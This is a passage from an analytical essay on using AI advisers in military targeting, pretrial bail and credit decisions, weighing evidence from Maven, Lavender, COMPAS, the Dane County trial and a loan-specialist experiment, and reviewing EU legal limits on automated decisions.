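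Checking would have taken little effort compared with the possible loss. If an analyst needed an hour to examine recent images of each target, 125 analysts could check 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. Most buildings are fixed, so analysts could also check them in the months before a war. Just Security argues that failing to verify a fixed target when its civilian use was visible in satellite images is hard to reconcile with article 57. Even officers who found the old entry convincing could not have been 99.9% certain based on a record that nobody had recently checked.

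A war crime generally requires intent, so an honest mistake based on old data would probably not qualify, though an American court-martial could convict a service member of negligently failing in a duty. The people who approve targets therefore risk far less from a false positive than the people who live near those targets. A commander who sets the bar for delegating to AI by the likely consequences for the staff will set it much too low.

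### Evidence from Maven and Lavender

The broadest data on Maven and civilian deaths come from Somalia, where the Pentagon introduced it in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, worked with Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, to compare alleged American strikes in the two years before and after. Bot Mutiny summarises the figures:

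| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The rest reflects a rise to 0.52 deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the numbers are small enough that this could be due to chance.

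The comparison also cannot isolate Maven's effect. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. His administration loosened the rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be safe, and it let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), Airwars' version of the study, Shabibi notes that the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven's algorithms remains classified. The study does support its more modest conclusion that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm.

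An accurate detection can still lead to a terrible decision. During the 2019 raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The American military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle whose occupants nobody had correctly identified. Software that finds more vehicles can also lower the base rate of hostile vehicles among those detected, because the ones people overlooked may be less likely to be hostile than the ones they were already watching.

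In February 2024, Bloomberg reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, and that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in snow. The journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* puts the first models' accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10%. These figures are too old to describe the current system. They also do not give Maven's predictive value, and the Bloomberg figures are for recognising tanks, which is easier than distinguishing a fighter from a civilian.

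Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven, the current system, could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and about 5,000 afterwards, while the ability to cross-check was quietly eroding. Processing a target does not mean attacking it. But checking 5,000 targets a day for ten minutes each would take 833 hours, or about 104 people working eight-hour shifts. If an army processes more targets without assigning more people to check them, it has to spend less time on each check.

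In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the Gaza war the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army approved its use after a sample check found it right about 90% of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, a check that would not catch a misidentified man.

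The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. The army and the interviewees disagree mainly about whether analysts judged each target or merely approved it, and the system's name and design do not show which happened. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the interviewees were anonymous and the army has not published its records.

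If the 90% figure was right and applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were misidentified. The officers also said the army permitted the deaths of 15 to 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant. Suppose a strike will kill 15 bystanders and every civilian death counts equally. To justify the strike, killing the militant would have to be worth almost 17 civilian lives at 90% certainty, and more than 15 with perfect identification. The limit on bystander deaths, which people set, therefore mattered far more to this calculation than the adviser's accuracy did.

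### The case for AI in targeting

Supporters of AI in targeting can point out that people make the same mistakes without it. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because targeters relied on an outdated map. NSPM-11 states that AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, told Shabibi and Airwars that the technology is critical to protecting civilians.

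That is plausible if armies use AI to look for reasons not to attack. For example, a program could compare every entry on the list of 1,000 targets, which includes 49 civilian buildings, with recent satellite images. If it flagged 90% of the 49 converted buildings and 5% of the others, analysts would have to examine about 92 buildings instead of 1,000. If they judged those correctly, about five civilian buildings would remain on the list.

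Central Command reportedly now uses more AI to verify targets, in response to a review that cited overreliance on AI. Errors in verifying targets have different consequences from errors in finding them. A false alarm from a program that searches for schools wastes some of an analyst's time, whereas mistaking a building for a barracks can lead to a strike that kills everyone inside. The search for schools should not replace other checks, because it will miss some schools.

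The other argument is that people die when decisions are slow. Suppose a truck may be a missile launcher about to kill 20 people in a town, and attacking the wrong truck would kill two. If each death counts equally, the threshold for attacking is a 2/22, or 9%, probability that the truck is a launcher. By this formula, waiting for near certainty would be a serious mistake, although Haque's view would still rule out an attack on such weak evidence. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that humans will always make the final decisions.

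This argument is strong for launchers and incoming missiles, but weak for a building that has been in the same place for decades. Unless planners have to show that each target is urgent, they end up treating every target at the pace that suits the most urgent ones. A faster adviser could allow more caution, because planners could use the time saved in finding a target to check it. Somalia suggests that armies may instead use the time to attack more often. If so, total civilian deaths can rise even when each strike becomes safer. An army that halves the harm per strike but carries out three times as many strikes will do 50% more harm, which only a corresponding military gain could justify.

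Retired Air Force Lieutenant General Bill Bender told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI targeting calls for legislative oversight, but he also worried that controls would remain after the systems had improved. If the Pentagon kept the records described in the Senate bill, showing which strikes used AI, how long people spent reviewing them and how many hit civilians, it could relax controls that proved unnecessary. Neither supporters nor critics can currently show from public data whether AI makes an otherwise similar strike more or less likely to kill civilians.

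### American and Chinese statements on human control

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But according to a Voice of America report that month, no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Catherine Thorbecke reports that Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control".

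An earlier, narrower but firmer commitment came in November 2024, when President Biden and Xi both affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's written account of their meeting. Bessent's version covers far more decisions but does not define involvement. An officer would be involved in the decision whether they had 20 seconds to veto a strike or a day to check the target.

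## Bail and credit decisions

A judge who jails a defendant before trial can release them the next day, and a borrower refused by one bank can apply to another. Both decisions are easier to reverse than an air strike, but some of the harm lasts. Release does not give back the days spent in jail, and it may not restore a job or home the defendant lost in the meantime.

Detention can also change how a case ends. Stevenson (2016) found that being held for unpaid bail makes defendants more likely to plead guilty. In types of case where the evidence tends to be weak, detention raised guilty pleas by 30% and added 18 months to the sentence. An innocent person who pleads guilty to get out of jail keeps the conviction. In Kentucky, even defendants who missed court or faced a new arrest while on release were less likely to receive a jail or prison sentence than those who had stayed in jail, according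 to *The Hidden Costs of Pretrial Detention Revisited* (2022). (That is a correlation, and the detained defendants may have faced stronger cases.)

Releasing a defendant can also do permanent harm, if that person then kills somebody. But a judge can usually still detain them later, whereas nobody can give back a month spent in jail.

For a borrower, a loan approval may be harder to reverse than a refusal. Someone refused a loan can usually try again, though it took OQ five years to get a ruling on her SCHUFA score. A borrower who cannot repay a mortgage may lose the home through foreclosure, along with much of what they paid for it.

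### Outcomes that nobody observes

Nobody can check an algorithm's prediction that a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. Lenders likewise can't check whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because the outcome is known only for people whom earlier decision-makers released or lent to. It differs from the problem with withdrawing life support, where the patient's death can make a wrong prognosis look right, because jailing someone leaves no outcome to compare with the prediction.

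The outcomes of released defendants can be a poor guide to the risk posed by jailed defendants with similar records, because judges also consider information that isn't in the records. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and a judge jails the 40 who threatened a witness in the courtroom. Of the 60 who go free, 6 are arrested again. An algorithm that uses only the records will estimate a 10% risk for all 100, although the 40 in jail may be much more dangerous.

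*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) partly gets around this problem using data from New York City, where courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random and some judges were much more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict one each see 100 defendants, and the two groups are alike on average. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court or commit a crime. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 do. Researchers can let the algorithm choose 10 more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90, because the outcomes for all 90 are known. If 6 of those 10 were among the 18, the remaining 80 include 12 who miss court or commit a crime, so the algorithm has chosen better than the strict judge with the same number of people jailed.

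This method gives no information about the 10 people whom even the lenient judge jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about how risky such defendants were.

"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" reports simulations in which an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce detention by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. It could also reduce racial disparities at the same time. An algorithm that matches the judges on one kind of error and beats them on the other is better however the two errors are weighted. But the choice of how many people to jail still depends on how the harm of detention compares with the harm of crime.

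Part of the gain came from the judges' inconsistency. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain that stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next most risky defendants. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people accused of something minor and jailed low-risk people accused of something serious. A model trained only to imitate the judges reduced crime more than the judges did, presumably because it copied their usual reasoning without their lapses.

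One objection is that judges may have had aims the algorithm didn't account for, such as keeping a parent employed. This is less of a problem than it would be in sentencing because New York's rules limited what judges could consider, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the gains persisted in checks for defendants' employment and marital status. Another objection is that "crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court. Missing a hearing does much less harm than an assault, and text reminders may prevent missed hearings without jail.

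A later reanalysis by the economist Ashesh Rambachan supports a narrower conclusion. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the New York judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing their decisions with a model's where those mistakes occurred was clearly an improvement, but replacing every decision had ambiguous results, depending on how one valued the two kinds of error. Both analyses assume that judges follow the algorithm, which they often do not.

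### The price of a month in jail

Setting a threshold for detention requires comparing time in jail with being the victim of a crime. Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, asked survey respondents to imagine themselves in both positions. The median respondent thought a day in jail was as bad as being burgled, three days as bad as being robbed, and a month as bad as suffering an aggravated assault. Answers varied little by race, gender or class, or by whether respondents had been in jail or been victims of crime. Stevenson and Mayson avoided putting prices on these harms because, as Inquest explains, a rich person can pay more than a poor one to avoid the same harm.

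Let V be the harm that a crime does to its victim and D the harm that detention does to the detainee. A detainee suffers D even if the prediction was right. Stevenson and Mayson argue that the court must count that harm in full, because American law forbids punishing people before trial. The gain from a correct detention, G, is therefore V − D, and the loss from a mistaken one, L, is D. The action threshold L/(L + G) becomes

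D/(D + V − D) = D/V.

If a month in jail is as bad as an aggravated assault, D equals V and the threshold for preventing one assault is 100%, so jailing someone for a month would only break even if the prediction were perfect.

Actual predictions fall far short of that. In a validation study of COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, defendants in the highest-risk group had a 2.5% chance of arrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month each to prevent one such offence. By the median respondent's values, this would do about 40 times as much harm as it prevented. A shorter detention would not improve the ratio much, because it would also prevent less crime. If the harm and the risk are spread evenly over the month, the ratio for a single day is the same.

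Arrest figures understate the risk because many crimes never lead to an arrest. If police made an arrest for only one violent offence in four, the monthly risk would be 10%, and detention would still do ten times as much harm as it prevented. Some violent offences are also much worse than an aggravated assault. If a killing is as bad as 1,000 such assaults, almost 4% of the violent offences would have to be killings before a 2.5% risk justified a month in jail.

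Another reply is that an accused person's suffering should count for less because they are probably guilty of something. But to justify detention at a 2.5% risk, the court would have to count it at only a fortieth of a victim's. Stevenson and Mayson note that such a discount is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence, though they acknowledge its appeal when someone has credibly threatened a particular person. A simpler argument for detention in that case is that the threat itself may make a serious crime far more likely than any score could show.

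Survey respondents judged imagined harms, and the median does not show how much the most frightened victims or the most vulnerable detainees would suffer. The survey also left out the fear that crime spreads and the cost of running jails. But these omissions would reverse the result only if they favoured detention by a factor of 40. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing risk score can identify people whom courts should detain, which seems right for scores used alone.

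Many published risk estimates are even less suitable because they do not specify the type of crime. According to *How Much Risk, and Risk of What?* (2026), which examined more than 15,000 people released on felony charges in New Mexico, many studies count petty misdemeanours together with the most serious felonies. A 30% risk of any arrest might be mostly a risk of shoplifting, for which V is much smaller than a month in jail.

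Detention may also cause some of the crime it is meant to prevent. In one study described in the Prison Policy Initiative's *Research roundup*, people released after one day in jail had a 24% risk of a new arrest, compared with 45% for those released after three days. These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because the Prison Policy Initiative campaigns against incarceration and courts may have held the riskier people for longer. The same roundup cites research from Harris County, Texas, which found that people held for at least a week on misdemeanour charges faced 11% more new misdemeanour charges within a month of their bail hearings than those who had been released. If detention leads to later crimes, G is smaller than V − D and the threshold is even higher.

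### What judges did with risk scores

Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants they released rose only slightly, and the change faded as they returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased. Kentucky did not get the drops in detention and crime that simulations like the New York one suggest are possible.

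Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) from 2017 to 2019. The PSA scores a defendant's risk from age and criminal history. A local formula turned the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail, where the defendant must deposit money to go free, or a signature bond, where a promise to return is enough. In a randomly chosen half of hearings, the court official saw the scores and the recommendation.

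Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of the cases:

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| The PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| The official imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| The official's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Showing officials the recommendation brought their decisions slightly closer to it but hardly changed how many people had to pay bail, and the decisions were no more accurate. An earlier analysis by several of the same researchers, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found tentative signs that the scores made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men rated as high-risk.

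Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared officials deciding alone with the PSA alone. For missed court dates, the officials did better if needless cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as failing to impose it on someone who then missed court. For violent crime, they did better at any ratio above 0.35. At lower ratios the results were inconclusive, and the PSA was not clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. Llama 3, an open language model given the same facts about each defendant, was also harsher and less accurate than the officials. Llama 3 is now old and received only a short description of its task, so its poor performance is weak evidence about current models.

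The final results were similar. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report that 28% of defendants faced new criminal charges when officials had seen the scores and 27% when they had not. Days in jail and racial disparities did not change either. Danser and colleagues suggest that the scores made little difference because they did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well and because cash bail deterred hardly anyone. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave well under cash bail but not under a signature bond.

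The second reason matters more for setting a threshold. Cash bail is warranted only if it would change what the defendant does. That was true in about 5% of cases in Dane County, even though 27% of defendants faced new charges. An adviser that predicted perfectly who would commit a crime would still have recommended bail for many people whose behavior it would not have changed. An adviser should therefore estimate how much the action would change the outcome, as well as how likely a bad outcome is.

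Other judges did much worse than their algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States whose judges often overrode a risk score. They compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate, because a lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both predict it equally well. By this measure, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing at random.

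The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the less skilled judges did, and for similar-looking defendants, but they made better use of information it did not have. The less skilled judges put too much weight on things like an out-of-state address. After seeing a case in which another defendant committed a serious violent crime while on release, they also jailed more low-risk defendants, which did not reduce misconduct. In a survey, the better judges said they paid more attention to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the others said they put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

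The results from Wisconsin and the mid-Atlantic city conflict less than they seem to. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail for many more people than the officials did, so its extra false positives were partly due to the county's choice of cut-off. In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues removed that difference by holding the release rate fixed. A stricter cut-off for recommending cash bail might have improved the PSA's results in Dane County, although its weak link to actual behaviour suggests not by much.

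These findings are a reason not to give every judge the same freedom to override. A court could record each judge's overrides, compare the outcomes at equal release rates, and require judges who do badly to give stronger reasons for overriding. Doing this fairly would require many cases per judge. The better and worse judges had similar demographics, politics and experience, except that the better ones were less likely to have worked in law enforcement, so a court could not identify them from their CVs.

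Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from research up to 2025 that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They found no sign that judges rely on the scores too much, whereas overreliance is the problem in many medical experiments. If judges reject good advice, giving them a better adviser is unlikely to help much.

### Changing the rule instead of the score

Some American courts have jailed fewer people by making release the default. In 2019, Harris County gave most people arrested for misdemeanours a right to prompt release without a hearing. It kept hearings for cases that might endanger the public, such as family violence and repeated drunk driving. Six years later, the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Ending Cash Bail for Most Misdemeanors Is Associated with Improved Public Safety* reported better public safety since the change, though the association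 does not prove that the rule caused the improvement.

New York abolished bail for most misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies. Davis Vanguard's *New York Bail Reform Reduces Recidivism, Study Finds* (2025) reports on an evaluation that followed defendants for 50 months and found that the law, as amended in 2020, reduced the use of money bail without making the public less safe. The Center for Justice Innovation's *Less Jail, More Safety?* (2026) is similarly positive about reforms in New Orleans and in Lucas County, Ohio. Those reforms included both a risk score and programmes that sent people to treatment instead of jail, so it is hard to say how much the score contributed.

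Releasing defendants by default fits the value of liberty found in the survey. If detention is almost never worthwhile for a minor charge, a court gains little from predicting who will be arrested again, and it can reserve hearings for the few cases in which that prediction might justify jail.

### COMPAS and unequal errors

In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, and argued that they were biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same thing for both races. ProPublica's own data supported both claims:

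| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated medium or high risk | 63% | 59% |

The conflict is mathematical, because no imperfect score can have the same predictive value and the same error rates in both groups when their base rates differ. Suppose the rating had a predictive value of 61% and a sensitivity of 62% in both groups. With these base rates, it would still wrongly flag 42% of black defendants who did not reoffend and 26% of white defendants who did not.

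The loss ratio determines which measure matters more. Suppose a court jailed everyone with a medium or high rating. If a wrongful detention is as bad as a correct one is good, the court gains 153 units per 1,000 black defendants and 64 per 1,000 white ones. If a wrongful detention is ten times as bad, the court loses about 1,800 units per 1,000 black defendants and 1,200 per 1,000 white ones. Northpointe's measure does not capture the larger loss among black defendants because it includes only how often the flagged people reoffended.

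Setting a separate cut-off for each race could equalise the false positive rates, but the court would then jail some white defendants who were less dangerous than black defendants it released. A higher cut-off for everyone is easier to defend. Detaining people on this rating does less harm than releasing them only if the loss ratio is below about 1.7 for black defendants and 1.4 for white ones. Anyone who thinks wrongful detention is worse than that should not detain people on the rating, whatever their race. Fewer people would be wrongly detained under a higher cut-off, although the error rates would still be unequal.

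The base rates may also be wrong. They are based on recorded offences, so if police are more likely to arrest black people for the same behaviour, the data will overstate the difference in risk. Recalibrating the score with the same records would not correct this. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS at sentencing but not to treat it as the deciding factor.

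### Whose losses a credit cut-off counts

The German credit dataset costs that Elkan criticised are 5 units for a default and 1 for refusing a good borrower. At those costs, lending is worthwhile only if the probability of repayment is above 5/6, or about 83%. About 70% of the 1,000 borrowers in the dataset repaid, so a bank that lent to all of them would gain 700 units and lose 1,500. A bank that couldn't tell applicants apart would do better to lend to none of them.

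The 5 and the 1 are the bank's own losses. A borrower also gains from a loan that works out and can lose from one that does not. Let b be the borrower's gain from a loan they repay and f their loss from one they default on, in the same units and compared with a refusal. The threshold for lending is then (5 + f)/(6 + f + b). With invented values for the borrower:

| Borrower's gain if they repay | Borrower's loss if they default | Probability of repayment needed to lend |
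|---|---|---|
| Not counted | Not counted | 83% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 10 | 75% |
| 1 | 10 | 88% |

Counting the borrower's interests can therefore lower the bar or raise it. A small loan for a car that lets someone take a job might resemble the second row. A mortgage might resemble the last row, if the borrower could rent a similar home and foreclosure would wipe out their savings. A bank has little reason to use either figure, because it does not bear those losses. A regulator that wants lenders to count them has to change what lenders gain and lose or limit the loans themselves.

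Selective labels are also a problem here, because the dataset covers only people who received loans. But a lender can collect the missing information more easily than a court can, by approving some applicants its model would refuse. Suppose it lends to 200 such applicants whose estimated chance of repaying is 75%. If the estimate is right, the lender loses 100 units. If 90% of them repay, it gains 80 units and learns that it has been turning away good customers. The experiment costs the lender little if the loans are small, but borrowers who default still bear their own losses.

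### How loan specialists used an AI score

At banks, the person who makes the final lending decision often sees a score first. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested whether showing that person less information helps. They recruited 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist judged simplified versions of real applications to the lender Home Credit, and the researchers knew whether each borrower had repaid on time. An AI model estimated the probability of repayment from data that included everything the specialists could see.

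Each specialist made ten decisions under each of five conditions, in random order:

| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The AI's full score, from 0 to 100 | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

The AI alone would have been right 82% of the time, and approving everybody 66% of the time. Specialists who saw only whether the score was above 50 were about 7% faster than those who saw the full score.

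The specialists decided better with less information because they gave their own reading of the application too much weight, even though the AI's score already reflected it. Suppose a specialist has doubts about an applicant and sees that the score is 55. The specialist may treat the doubts as new evidence and refuse the loan. A message saying only that the score is above 50 sounds more encouraging, because it also covers applicants who scored 80 or 90, so the specialist is more likely to approve.

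Dreyfuss and Hoong derived the cut-off from theory. They argue that the best place to divide the scores is usually close to the point where someone relying on the AI alone would change their decision. They paid specialists 10 cents for each correct approval and each correct refusal, so wrong approvals and wrong refusals cost the same and that point was 50%. With the German dataset's costs, it would be 83%. The experiment did not test unequal costs, but the poor results with cut-offs of 30 and 70 suggest that a message with the wrong cut-off helps little.

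This complicates the case for advisers that report probabilities. A probability lets users apply their own loss ratio, but these specialists used the probabilities badly. A yes-or-no message led to better decisions only because the designers knew the specialists' loss ratio and built it into the message. Many specialists, when asked, preferred a cut-off above 50, perhaps because their training had taught them to worry more about making bad loans than about turning down good ones. Of the 149 specialists, 69 preferred to see the full score.

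The specialists also had no information that the AI lacked, so the best policy in this experiment was to remove them from the decision, which would have raised accuracy from 74% to 82%. But a loan officer who has checked an applicant's documents or spoken to their employer may know something useful, and a blunt message would make it harder to weigh that knowledge against a borderline score. All the applicants had received loans, so the experiment provides no evidence about people Home Credit had refused.

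### Legal limits on relying on a score

Under article 22 of the GDPR, people have a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it, and when the person has given explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Since the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling of 2023, article 22 has also covered agencies whose scores largely determine what lenders do. (The GDPR does not cover the work of criminal justice authorities, which has its own directive.)

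A second ruling, in case C‑203/22 (February 2025), concerned a woman in Austria whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Telling her how different personal data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The ruling makes wrong refusals easier to reverse, because a person who knows which entry led to a refusal can correct it and apply again.

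The EU's AI Act classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, except when the purpose is to detect fraud. Systems that help law enforcement assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend are also high-risk, and the Act bans such predictions if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality, keep logs and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Many lenders will also have to assess a system's effect on people's fundamental rights before using it.

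These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to move the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The ban on predicting crime from profiling alone has applied since February 2025.

None of these rules sets a minimum probability that a score is right before a lender or court can act on it. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and article 22 can require a human to review a decision but does not require the reviewer to be more accurate than the score. If the loan specialists in the experiment had reviewed every decision the AI made, their bank would have met a requirement for human involvement but made more mistakes.
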